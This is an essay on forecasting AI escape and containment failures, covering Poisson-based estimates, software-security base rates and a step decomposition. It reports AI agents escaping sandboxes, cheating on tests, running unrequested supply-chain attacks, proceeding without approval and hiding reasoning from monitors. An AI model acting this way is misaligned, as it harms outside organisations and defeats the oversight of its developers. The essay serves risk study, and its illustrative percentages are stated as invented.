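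Other priors change only the exponent. Sevilla and Erdil start with a prior weight of 1/λ, the only one that stays the same whatever unit of time the forecaster uses. It gives an exponent of k, which fails for an event that has never happened, because k is then zero and a quiet window becomes certain. They therefore add one imaginary event and recommend k + 1 for a record of fixed length. Laplace's rule gives the same result as its trials become infinitely short. For the three quiet years, an exponent of k + 1 gives a 25% probability of failure.

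### Five failures or one?

Suppose a company had five containment failures in nine months, and we want the chance of at least one more in the next three months. With k = 5, T = 0.75 years and t = 0.25 years, the Jeffreys formula gives 1 − 0.75^5.5, or 79%.

Now suppose all five failures happened because one technician left one connection open. That mistake is the only independent event, so k = 1 and the formula gives 1 − 0.75^1.5, or 35%.

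| Method | None in three years, next year | One in nine months, next three months | Five in nine months, next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| k/T put straight into the Poisson formula | 0% | 28% | 81% |
| Prior of 1/λ, exponent k | 0% | 25% | 76% |
| Jeffreys prior, exponent k + 0.5 | 13% | 35% | 79% |
| Laplace with very short trials, exponent k + 1 | 25% | 44% | 82% |

With five events, the choice of method changes the probability by only six percentage points, while counting them as one event instead of five changes the Jeffreys estimate by 44 points. A forecaster with several incidents on record should therefore focus on whether they share a cause. The prior matters more when there are few events on record. Sevilla and Erdil show this with earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. Using only the last three, their method gave a 62% chance of another before 2030, compared with 76%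 from Laplace's rule with monthly trials. Using 14 earthquakes since 1906, and yearly trials for Laplace's rule, the two methods gave 56% and about 60%.

The dates of the incidents give some evidence of clustering. If five independent failures fell at random over nine months of equal length, the chance that all five landed in the same month would be 1 in 6,561. A shared cause would explain such a cluster much better than chance. Evenly spread dates are weaker evidence that the failures were independent, because one unrepaired fault can cause failures for months.

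Real incidents often fall between having one shared cause and having entirely separate causes. The failures in tests built by Irregular came from several developers' models but shared a vendor, and OpenAI's agents left behind access that later agents used. If the five incidents in the example had two separate causes, the forecast would be 51%, and with three causes it would be 63%. A forecaster who thinks one cause and five causes are equally likely can average the forecasts for those two cases to get 57%.

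The right count also depends on the question. The probability of at least one more failure depends on how often a new series starts, unless the old one is still running. A connection left open can make another failure within days even more likely than the 79% estimate implies. To forecast how many companies will suffer an intrusion, we also need the size of each series.

The forecast also depends on how the start of the record was chosen. If the nine months begin on the day of the first failure, that failure was certain to be included, and Sevilla and Erdil advise leaving it out of the count. The Jeffreys forecast then falls from 79% to 73% for five separate failures. For a single cluster that began on the first day, it falls from 35% to 13%, because the count for the nine months is now zero.

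### Counting runs instead of months

A month in which a developer launches a million agents has more chances for a failure than a month in which it launches a thousand. Measuring exposure in runs instead of years accounts for this. If each run has a probability p of causing a failure and the developer makes n independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), which is the same formula as before with runs in place of years.

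Anthropic, for example, had three incidents in 141,006 runs. At that rate, another 50,000 runs would produce about 1.06 expected incidents and a 65% probability of at least one. The Jeffreys formula, with runs in place of T and t, also gives 65%. But all three incidents came from one misunderstanding about internet access, and counting them as one event lowers the Jeffreys result to 37%. Even that figure holds only if the next 50,000 runs use test environments with the same fault.

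When nobody publishes the number of runs, forecasters may have to use a substitute measure of exposure. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven, taken from California's vehicle records, as the exposure for self-driving car accidents. For deepfakes, it estimates how many people have the software from the popularity of open-source projects on GitHub. The method also corrects for reporting delay, which would otherwise make the most recent months look safer than they were.

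But runs differ in risk, and a small test can miss the dangerous ones. Suppose one task in 10,000 leads an agent to break out half the time and the others never do. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has a 90% chance of including no dangerous ones, so it will probably find no failures, even though a million runs would produce about 50.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour, even if a single attempt would probably not trigger it. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a scale where the highest risks grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line to the larger number of queries expected in real use.

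Tests of one forecasting method used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of requests. The method depends on the test requests resembling those in real use, and these tests did not cover containment failures. Applying it to containment would require estimating the chance of an escape for each task, which means running long agent tasks many times.

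### When the rate rises or a repair lowers it

The hazard rate per year is the number of runs per year multiplied by the hazard per run. Either can change during the window. To allow for this, cut the window into slices again and give each slice its own rate. The chance that a slice of length d stays quiet is e^(−λd), with that slice's λ. Multiplying these chances together adds up the exponents, so

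P = 1 − e^(−Λ)

where Λ (capital lambda) is the total number of failures expected in the window, or the area under the curve of the rate.

If the rate starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially at a rate g, the expected number of failures over a period t is Λ = λ₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g. For example, if the rate starts at one failure every two years and doubles every six months, λ₀ is 0.5 and g is about 1.39 per year. After one year e^(gt) is 4, so Λ is 0.5 × 3/1.39, or about 1.08. The probability of at least one failure that year is 1 − e^(−Λ), or about 66%. If the rate stayed at its starting value, the probability would be 39%.

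The failure rate is the number of runs per unit of time multiplied by the hazard per run, so the exponential growth rates of these two factors add. If the number of runs doubles every six months while the hazard per run halves, the failure rate stays level. The failure rate quadruples every six months if both factors double.

Growth also makes a nine-month average lag behind the current rate. Forecasters can correct for this by measuring both the past record and the forecast window in exposure, such as the number of runs, instead of months. If the number of runs doubles every six months, the next three months will contain 64% as many runs as the past nine, although the period is only a third as long. Using that ratio in the Jeffreys formula raises the forecast for the single cluster from 35% to 52%, and for five separate failures from 79% to 93%.

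Safeguards lower the hazard, and developers tend to add them just after an incident, when the count is at its highest. In Anthropic's simulated replays, newer models took seriously harmful actions about three-eighths as often as Mythos 5. If a company's hazard per run fell to three-eighths of its current level and the number of runs stayed the same, the forecast would drop from 35% to 16% if the past failures are counted as a single cluster, and from 79% to 48% if they are counted as five separate failures.

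Forecasters can easily overestimate how much a repair helps, because it removes only the hazard from the fault that somebody found. When OpenAI resumed hacking tests after its repairs in July, agents found another way onto the internet within about a day. A forecaster could split the failure rate between the repaired fault and everything else, and reduce only the first part.

### Quiet time before a deadline

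A forecast for a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without a failure, because less time remains. At a constant rate of one failure a year, the chance of a failure before 31 December is 63% on 1 January. If no failure occurs, it falls to 39% at the end of June, 22% at the end of September and 8% at the end of November. A forecaster who still says 63% at the end of November has in effect raised her estimate of the rate about twelvefold, even though no failure has occurred.

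When the failure rate is uncertain, time without a failure also lowers the estimate of that rate. After one failure in nine months, the Jeffreys formula gives a 72% chance of failure in the next year. If six months of that year pass without a failure, T grows to 15 months, t shrinks to six, and the forecast for the remaining six months falls to 40%. Without revising the rate, the forecast would be 47%.

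If the failure rate is rising, the forecast should fall more slowly as time passes without a failure, because most of the risk lies late in the window. In the example where the rate doubles every six months, two-thirds of the year's expected failures fall in the second half. Six months without a failure therefore lower the forecast from 66% to 51%, compared with 42% under a constant rate.

*ForesightFlow* (2026), a method for detecting trades on inside information in prediction markets, models prices in a market without news as decaying at a constant rate. Even a contract that eventually pays out tends to get cheaper while traders wait for the event. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) therefore subtracts the expected decay before testing whether traders had advance knowledge. The price in a market on AI escape may likewise fall only because another month has passed without an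 escape.

A constant rate can fit badly. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) reports that regulatory decisions showed two timing patterns and that a single rate matched neither. Prices for several deadlines on the same event can reveal a poor fit. On 21 February 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), Polymarket contracts on a US strike on Iran traded at 20 cents for a strike by 28 February, 63 cents by 31 March and 75 cents by 31 December.

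If those prices are read as probabilities, they imply a daily hazard of about 3.2% for the first week, 2.5% for March and 0.14% for the rest of the year. A forecaster who projected the first week's rate to the end of December would have put the probability of a strike above 99.9%. Traders evidently thought that a strike would probably come soon or not at all. The hazard of a containment failure can also fall over time, for example if a developer plans one month of risky tests and then a pause.

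All of this assumes that no failures occurred in the periods when none were recorded. Anthropic's January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, and anyone who lowered a forecast during that time because nothing seemed to have happened was relying on a record that omitted the incident.

### The first ever and another one

Forecasting another third-party intrusion is different from forecasting the first autonomous replication, even over the same period. Third-party intrusions have already happened, so we know they are possible, and the count gives some evidence of their rate. The count for autonomous replication is zero, so the forecast depends mostly on the prior.

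Laplace's rule tends to overestimate the probability of first-ever events. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes this to the 50% chance that the rule assigns to the first trial, and recommends a lower starting value based on comparable cases or common sense. Laplace used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise the next day, and got about 1.8 million to one from 5,000 years of sunrises. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that he gave no special weight to the possibility that the sun always rises. For AI systems, the corresponding possibility is that no present system can do the thing being forecast.

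Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that autonomous replication is impossible for the systems of the next few years and that it happens on average once every two years. Three years without a replication would be certain in the first case and have a 22% chance in the second, so afterwards she should give the second case a probability of 18%. In that case, the chance of at least one replication in the next year is 39%, so her overall forecast is 18% of 39%, or about 7%. One confirmed replication would rule out the first case and raise her forecast to 39%. A single event can therefore justify an increase that would look like an overreaction if she were forecasting another intrusion.

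The length of the quiet record is also debatable, because years in which no AI system could have replicated itself are not evidence that capable systems won't. With three relevant quiet years, the Jeffreys formula gives a 13% probability for the next year. If systems have been able to replicate themselves for only six months, it gives 42%, though the higher figure reflects a lack of data more than any sign of danger. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their own rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, and prefer a prior based on background knowledge when the forecaster has any.

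## Which base rates from software security apply to AI systems?

Forecasters who find the record of AI incidents too short can borrow a base rate from software security, where people have counted flaws, break-ins and outbreaks since the 1980s. A borrowed rate helps only if the past events resemble the one being forecast and forecasters know how many opportunities those events had to occur. Statistics on the events most like an AI escape tend to lack that number, and most of the statistics that include a good estimate of it cover other kinds of events.

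### Ways out of a sandbox

A sandbox exit most closely resembles the use of an escape vulnerability, a flaw that lets a program out of the enclosure it runs in. The enclosure can be a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, or a container, which is lighter because programs in different containers share one operating system. It can also be a web browser's sandbox, which keeps the code on a malicious page away from the rest of the computer.

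New escape vulnerabilities turn up in all of these. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns the virtual-machine maker VMware, patched three flaws that attackers were already exploiting and could combine to break out of a virtual machine. In November 2025 the maintainers of runc, a widely used program for starting containers, patched three flaws that could let a program escape its container. The CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, includes such flaws but doesn't record how many sandboxes ran the flawed software or how many programs tried to escape. Counting its entries therefore doesn't give a failure rate per sandbox or per run.

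There is at least some evidence of attackers using browser escapes in practice. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) names at least four from 2025. Every escape it analysed from that year went through some part of the underlying operating system or hardware, and none relied on a flaw in the browser sandbox itself. A forecaster who had looked only at the record of flaws in the sandbox would have missed all of them. OpenAI's agents escaped in a similar way in May 2026, when they reached the internet through the server that supplied their software.

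### Zero-days

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, where Charrier and her co-authors work, also publishes a yearly count of zero-days, which it defines as vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. The group tracked 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These figures can only be expressed as a rate per year, because nobody knows how many attempts attackers made or how many flaws they could have used.

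The zero-day count is relevant to sandbox exits through flaws that the defenders don't know about, and to intrusions into well-maintained systems. Zero-day counts don't include the easier intrusions that make up much of the AI record, such as Gemini's, which relied on guessed passwords and exposed credentials, so they are a poor guide to those intrusions.

The number of zero-days also does not track the number of break-ins. Charrier and colleagues report that several attacks discovered in 2025 chained three or more vulnerabilities together, so a single objective added three or more to the total. By contrast, attackers in an extortion campaign that year exploited one or two flaws in Oracle's business software, then emailed executives at numerous organisations.

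The count also depends on detection. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. The researchers think browsers have become harder to attack, but also that attackers have become better at hiding.

### The share of published flaws that anyone exploits

Most published vulnerabilities never lead to a known attack, and several organisations have estimated the share that do. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates daily how likely attackers are to exploit each vulnerability. The Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* draws on several years of EPSS data. Empirical Security (2026), a company whose founders helped create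 EPSS, gives a newer estimate. Two other security companies, Root Evidence and VulnCheck, do their own counts. VulnCheck's figures are from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

| Who counted | Exploited | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | about 14,000, ever | 237,687 published vulnerabilities | about 6% |
| Empirical Security | not stated, ever | all published vulnerabilities | about 2.5% |
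| Root Evidence | 3,769, confirmed | 253,912 published vulnerabilities | 1.5% |
| Garrity | 495, new in the first half of 2026 | vulnerabilities published in those six months | 1.4% |

The highest estimate is about four times the lowest, partly because the organisations that count exploited vulnerabilities require different kinds of evidence. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), the company identified 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while CISA added 245 to its catalogue. Exploitation can also be limited to very few organisations. In the EPSS data, half of the exploited vulnerabilities never appeared at more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than 10% of organisations.

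The number of exploited vulnerabilities can rise even as their share of published vulnerabilities falls. Garrity found that the ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, exploited vulnerabilities rose by 10% over the previous six months, while published ones rose by 45%. *Security Stagflation* (Center for Internet Security, 2026) cites FIRST's projection of about 66,000 published vulnerabilities for the whole year, and FIRST names discovery with AI tools as one cause of the surge. The newest exploitation counts will also grow as evidence comes in, because the median vulnerability in Garrity's data took 80 days from publication to known exploitation.

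In a forecast, these shares can answer the narrow question of whether attackers will use a published escape flaw in a product. Even for that question, they fit AI agents badly. Criminals and spies ignore most flaws because they need only a few good ones, so a share of 1.4% reflects what attackers want at least as much as what they can do. An agent doing a task in ExploitGym has to exploit the flaw it has been assigned, even if nobody else ever found that flaw worth the trouble.

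### Breaches per organisation and per year

Unlike the vulnerability counts, Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) gives a yearly probability per organisation. It estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant security incident in the next twelve months, up from 2.5% in 2008. The chance is 8.4% in the information sector, which includes software publishers. The analysis runs to the end of 2024 and draws on a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents.

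These percentages are relevant to third-party intrusion, seen from the victim's side, and to the theft of a developer's weights. They are too broad for either because they include ransomware, fraud, accidental disclosure and system failures. The Cyentia researchers don't know how many organisations exist, so they divide by the number already in their incident database. That leaves out every organisation that has never had a known incident, which biases the percentages upward, and the researchers call the result an upper bound. The count also omits incidents that never became public, which biases the percentages downward.

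Size also makes a large difference. In the same study, organisations with yearly revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion were about 2.5 times as likely to have an incident as the median organisation. If we apply that multiple to the typical 9.3%, an AI developer of that size has a probability of about 23%, whereas the rate for the same company's sector is 8.4%.

Organisation-wide breach rates are also too coarse to show intrusions by AI agents. About 3,000 incidents enter the public record each quarter, or 12,000 a year. Even if all 80 incidents alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI were intrusions into outside organisations, they would be less than 1% of a year's total. If intrusions by AI agents increased tenfold, the rise in the overall breach rate would probably be within its margin of error.

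### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from 2025. Its figures are shares of those breaches, so they can't give a yearly probability on their own. Attackers started by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases and by abusing credentials, such as stolen passwords, in 13%. These two shares exclude breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse of access. The longer version, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), adds that credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of breaches. These figures are reasonable first guesses about the route for a forecaster who already expects a third-party intrusion. Gemini's three intrusions all began with credentials.

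Errors account for about 8% of all breaches. Misconfiguration is one of the three most common errors, so its share must be smaller. Verizon uses the term to include putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. In the table of 2026 AI cases, ten entries have a clear verdict on the barrier, and in four of those it was missing by mistake. A forecaster who assumed 8% for missing barriers would therefore have been far too low for 2026, but 40% is no better as a general rate because all four cases come from one vendor's tests.

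The error share has also fallen, from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% in 2025 and 8% in 2026, for reasons that have little to do with errors. For the latest edition, Verizon collected data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware groups, which lowered the error share by adding breaches of other kinds to the total. Verizon reports in the long version that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before.

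Verizon's other measurements may be more useful for containment. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, which makes it less odd that one testing vendor was involved in so many of the AI cases. Organisations are also slow to fix vulnerabilities they have been told about. They fully patched only 26% of those in CISA's catalogue in 2025, and the median time to a complete patch was 43 days. In the long version's analysis of more than a billion scanner records, 60% to 70% of these vulnerabilities were still open a week after detection. AI developers may well patch faster than the average company. Still, because these rates are calculated from a known total of vulnerabilities, they give forecasters some evidence about whether a published escape route will still exist a week later.

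### Self-spreading programs

The natural precedent for autonomous replication is the worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. In November 1988, Robert Morris released the first one to cause serious trouble on the internet. By a common estimate, it infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours in 2001, and Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines within about ten minutes in 2003. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in 2017. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 packages in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software.

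Those are five outbreaks in roughly 38 years, a rate of 0.13 a year and a yearly probability of about 12%. The list is only a selection, though, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how big an outbreak must be to count. A forecaster who included 20 outbreaks would get 41%, and one who counted every self-spreading program would get near certainty.

Worms also differ from AI systems in size. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit into a single network packet. A large language model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a copy needs expensive hardware to run. An agent's software is small and could spread more easily if it kept using a model on the developer's servers, but the developer could then cut off its access. The worm record is some evidence about how far a self-copying program spreads once it is running on networks where many machines share a flaw. It isn't evidence about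 how often an AI system would start copying itself, because in every case a person wrote the worm to spread and then released it.

### Two answers to the same question

Suppose the question is whether an agent at a particular AI developer will break out of its sandbox at least once in the next year.

A forecaster could treat the developer as an ordinary company in the information sector and estimate an 8.4% chance of at least one incident in a year. Assuming a constant rate, that is 0.088 expected incidents a year. To count only incidents that begin with an exploited vulnerability, she can multiply the rate by Verizon's 31%, which gives a probability of 2.7%.

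Another forecaster could start from the four browser-sandbox escapes of 2025. A rate of four a year gives a 98% chance that someone in the world will use at least one such escape in the next year, or 96% with the Jeffreys formula. To apply this to one developer, the forecaster has to guess how many of the world's escapes that developer's agents would have the access and ability to use.

| Starting point | Expected per year | Chance of at least one |
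|---|---|---|
| Incidents at an information-sector company | 0.088 | 8.4% |
| Only those that begin with an exploited vulnerability | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| All four sandbox escapes apply to the developer | 4 | 98% |
| One escape in ten applies | 0.4 | 33% |
| One escape in a hundred applies | 0.04 | 3.9% |

The company rate and the full escape rate differ by a factor of about 46. No published data establish the fraction that would reconcile them, so the second forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing that fraction. Widening the question from one developer to at least one of six would also raise the 8.4% to 41%, if the developers' incidents were independent.

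The events of 2026 don't settle which forecaster was closer. If OpenAI's connected failures between May and July count as one event, a company with a rate of 0.088 a year would have one about every eleven years on average. The failures would then be surprising but wouldn't refute the ordinary rate, especially since anyone who tests the rate on OpenAI has picked the company because of those failures.

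### The reference-class problem

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866. He pointed out that any single thing belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that each may have a different frequency. Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class its name, later advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

His advice is hard to follow here. A hacking test that OpenAI ran in August 2026 belongs to at least four classes: everything software companies do, programs in sandboxes, hacking tests with AI agents, and such tests on OpenAI's systems after the July repairs. Each class resembles the case more closely than the one before it but contains fewer cases, so a forecaster has to choose between more data and a closer match. No run count has been published for the last class.

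Breach statistics mostly describe outsiders who must first find a way in, whereas an AI agent starts inside, on the developer's hardware, with a task and the tools to carry it out. The nearest human equivalent is an employee who abuses legitimate access. Such employees caused just under 4% of the breaches in the long version of Verizon's breach report, and the recorded motive in 60% of those cases was convenience. A typical example is someone who emails company data to a personal account in order to work from home. An agent that leaves its sandbox to finish a task resembles that employee more than it resembles the usual picture of a hacker. But these employees' share of breaches can't be converted into a rate per employee, much less per agent.

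Human attackers and AI agents differ even more in how freely they can make attempts. People who hold a zero-day have a reason to use it sparingly, since each use may reveal it. Verizon notes that attackers can develop and maintain only so many exploits at once, and warns that AI tools could invalidate that assumption. If a single attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a particular way out, 100 attempts have about a 1% chance of finding it, and 20,000 have an 86% chance. OpenAI ran at least 20,000 agents on ExploitGym in one week.

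That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model are not. If the model has a blind spot, all 20,000 copies share it, and the extra attempts add little. If one copy succeeds and leaves a message for the others, a single discovery leads to hundreds of escapes. Running many agents therefore raises the chance of a first escape by less than the simple formula implies, but raises the number of later escapes by much more.

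Ordinary breaches and AI incidents also become public in different ways. Disclosure laws have brought many ordinary breaches into public databases, but slowly. Cyentia Institute found an apparent drop in incidents at the end of 2024, which disappeared when its researchers checked a second source that follows current news. Many of the AI cases became public because companies searched their own transcripts or because outsiders found traces by chance. A difference between the two recorded rates may therefore reflect only who was looking for incidents.

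Accidental releases from biological laboratories raise the same problems. After the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, researchers caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing within about a year, and the Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory, one of whom died. A forecaster can count these as three releases, one for each city, or as four, because two people in Beijing caught the virus separately. Calculating a rate per laboratory-year or per hour of work with the virus would require figures that hardly anyone collects. Disclosure can take more than a decade. Anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, and the authorities blamed tainted meat until 1992. The comparison is more helpful for accidents, such as a connection left open by mistake, than for an AI system's attempts to escape, because a virus doesn't look for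 a way out.

### Are these just ordinary security failures?

Some people think the ordinary rates apply because nothing unusual happened in the Hugging Face attack. Readers made this argument in the comments on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. One commenter writes that software has been "going rogue" since the Morris worm, and that botnets were competing for their victims' computing power long before ChatGPT. In this view, a language model is a hacking tool like a port scanner, only more powerful, and the frightening part is how few software companies take security seriously. Others point out that researchers find and patch flaws in virtual machines fairly regularly, and that OpenAI had opened its sandbox to a package server that turned out to be the weak point.

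If the argument is right, a forecaster should treat an AI developer much like any other company with mediocre security. Exploitation data give the argument some support, since they show no jump as AI models improved. Garrity counted roughly 200 vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities in general. Root Evidence found record numbers of published vulnerabilities but no matching increase in exploitation.

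Other commenters reply that the model is itself the hacker. They argue that nobody gives a port scanner a goal and leaves it to work out how to reach it, or expects it to try something else when the first method fails. One, who claims to be a licensed security professional, adds that attackers can now have as many top-level hackers as they can afford, working around the clock, and that the price will keep falling. The commenters are pseudonymous, and neither side offers a measurement. But researchers could test the claim that goal-directed systems increase the number and persistence of attempts even when the flaws stay the same.

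The AI Security Institute's tests provide some evidence for that claim. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although a base rate for sandbox flaws or misconfiguration would have been the same for both models. The exploitation data don't contradict this, because they mainly track attacks on the public's computers, and an agent that breaks out of a test may never appear in them. Nearly all the public disclosures of AI containment failures also came after 20 July 2026, which is later than the data cover. Garrity's figures end in June 2026, Verizon's in November 2025 and Cyentia's yearly probabilities in 2024.

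The two sides are mostly talking about different parts of the probability. Software statistics are decent evidence about whether a barrier has a hole and how long the hole stays open. The ordinary-failure argument is strong on that point, so a developer's patching record and network set-up probably deserve as much attention as its models. The software record is close to useless for estimating the number of attempts or the chance that an agent uses a hole it finds, because it reflects attacks by people who had other aims and had to pay for every try. A forecaster who applies a yearly breach rate unchanged implicitly assumes that an AI developer's agents will try about as hard, and about as often, as the criminals and spies who attack an average company.

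### Do forecasts of AI escape use these rates?

A forecaster who relies on a software base rate should state the reference class, the denominator and the adjustment so that others can check them. A market price doesn't include this information. The 82% on Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* question, for example, combines many people's trades without recording whether any of them had looked at worms, zero-days or anything else. The commenter who invoked the Morris worm didn't give a rate for worms either. The exploit-hazard model that uses the same Poisson formula would need an estimate of what agents attempt before it could forecast an escape.

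## Can an escape be forecast by estimating each step that leads to it?

When the record of incidents is too short and no borrowed base rate fits, a forecaster can break an escape into steps, estimate each one and multiply. The system must be able to get out, it must try, the barriers must fail, nobody must stop it before it reaches the threshold in the question, and the event must become known:

P(event) = P(able) × P(tries) × P(barriers fail) × P(not stopped) × P(known)

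Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. For example, P(barriers fail) is the chance that the barriers fail against a model that is able to escape and is trying to.

### One run and many runs

Suppose the question is whether an agent at one developer will escape its sandbox and enter an outside organisation's systems, and whether the public will learn of it within the year. The percentages for the five steps below are invented to show the arithmetic.

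| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is able to get out | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| It tries in a given run | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| The barriers fail | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| The event becomes known | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| **Result for one run** | 0.000003% | 0.0024% | 0.34% |
| **Result for 10,000 runs** | 0.03% | 21% | 95% |
| **Result for 100,000 runs** | 0.3% | 76% | 95% |

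For one run, the high result is more than 100,000 times the low one, although no step varies by more than a factor of 100. Either extreme requires all five estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the product spans a factor of only about 560. But the errors may well be linked, since a more capable model could be better at both defeating barriers and avoiding detection.

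With many runs, the forecaster can't treat every step as a fresh draw. If the model is unable to get out, it is unable in all 100,000 runs. The ability step therefore stays outside the part of the formula that depends on the number of runs:

P = a × (1 − (1 − q)^n)

Here a is P(able), q is the product of the probabilities of the other four steps, and n is the number of runs. Applying the full five-step product to each run instead would give 91% for 100,000 runs in the middle column, which is more than the 80% chance that the model can escape at all.

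Runs can share other steps too. If they all use identical sandboxes, perhaps either every serious attempt gets through or none does. The 1% for barrier failure then also moves outside the brackets, and the middle result for 100,000 runs falls from 76% to 0.8%. Most developers are probably between these cases, with several set-ups that each serve many runs.

Someone who thinks all three columns are equally likely should average their final probabilities of escape, which gives 39% for 10,000 runs. Averaging the single-run probabilities first and then applying the number of runs gives a figure close to 100%, because the high column accounts for most of that average.

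### Evidence that a system is able to get out

The best-known measurements of ability concern autonomous replication. AISI's test set, RepliBench, divides replication into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights, starting the copy on other computers and keeping it running. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI considered models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computing resources.

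A model that averages a 60% success rate on the parts of replication can have a much lower chance of completing all of them. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of four necessary parts, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. If it managed three parts 80% of the time and never managed the fourth, its average would still be 60%, but it could not replicate at all. AISI's remark about computing resources suggests that the real results were uneven in this way.

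AISI intends the tests mainly to show when a model can't replicate. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't, but success on all of them doesn't guarantee that it can. Poor results therefore justify a low P(able), but good results alone don't justify a high one. The tests also took place in what AISI calls controlled, simplified environments. Its published results for the five best models date from the third quarter of 2025, so they are a weak guide to the models of late 2026.

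Some models already have a high P(able) for a sandbox exit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, got out of a web browser's sandbox during testing and ran commands on the computer running the browser. A forecaster could reasonably set P(able) near 100% for a sandbox exit and far lower for autonomous replication by the same model.

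### Evidence that it tries

AISI has measured how often models break the rules of its hacking tests. It counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly prohibited and the model takes it to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures are closer to upper limits on P(tries) for those tests than to estimates of it, because an attempt to leave the sandbox would normally count as cheating, but so would many milder actions.

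In September 2026 AISI reported on a later test of more serious behaviour, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets by compromising software they rely on. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Nobody had requested the attacks, and the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests.

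Those are rates of completed attacks, so they already include both the chance of trying and the chance of succeeding against simulated defences. Using 29.2% as P(tries) and then multiplying by a separate chance that the barriers fail would count the difficulty of the attack twice.

Most of the evidence suggests that models don't try to replicate autonomously. According to Transformer, AISI said there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. This supports a low estimate of P(tries) for replication, but it doesn't show how often agents break into other systems to finish a task.

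### Evidence that barriers fail and nobody intervenes

How often barriers fail depends heavily on the barrier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges in the company's hacking benchmark remained unsolved, and that neither Astra nor Sol solved any in the top difficulty class. But Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, some in widely used software. The strongest defences still seem to hold, but a forecaster has to judge whether a developer's test environment comes close to that standard. In several of the 2026 incidents the barrier was missing altogether, so P(barriers fail) is close to 100% for those runs.

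The chance that nobody stops the system depends on what the forecasting question counts as an escape. A system can leave a sandbox before anyone reads an alert, but if it must also set up copies on 50 devices, defenders have more time. The extra time helps only if people act, and in June 2026 OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm about it.

Human approval is also an uncertain safeguard. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that in independent tests Astra sometimes asked for permission and carried on without receiving it. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it can keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. An estimate of P(not stopped) based on older models could therefore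 be too low.

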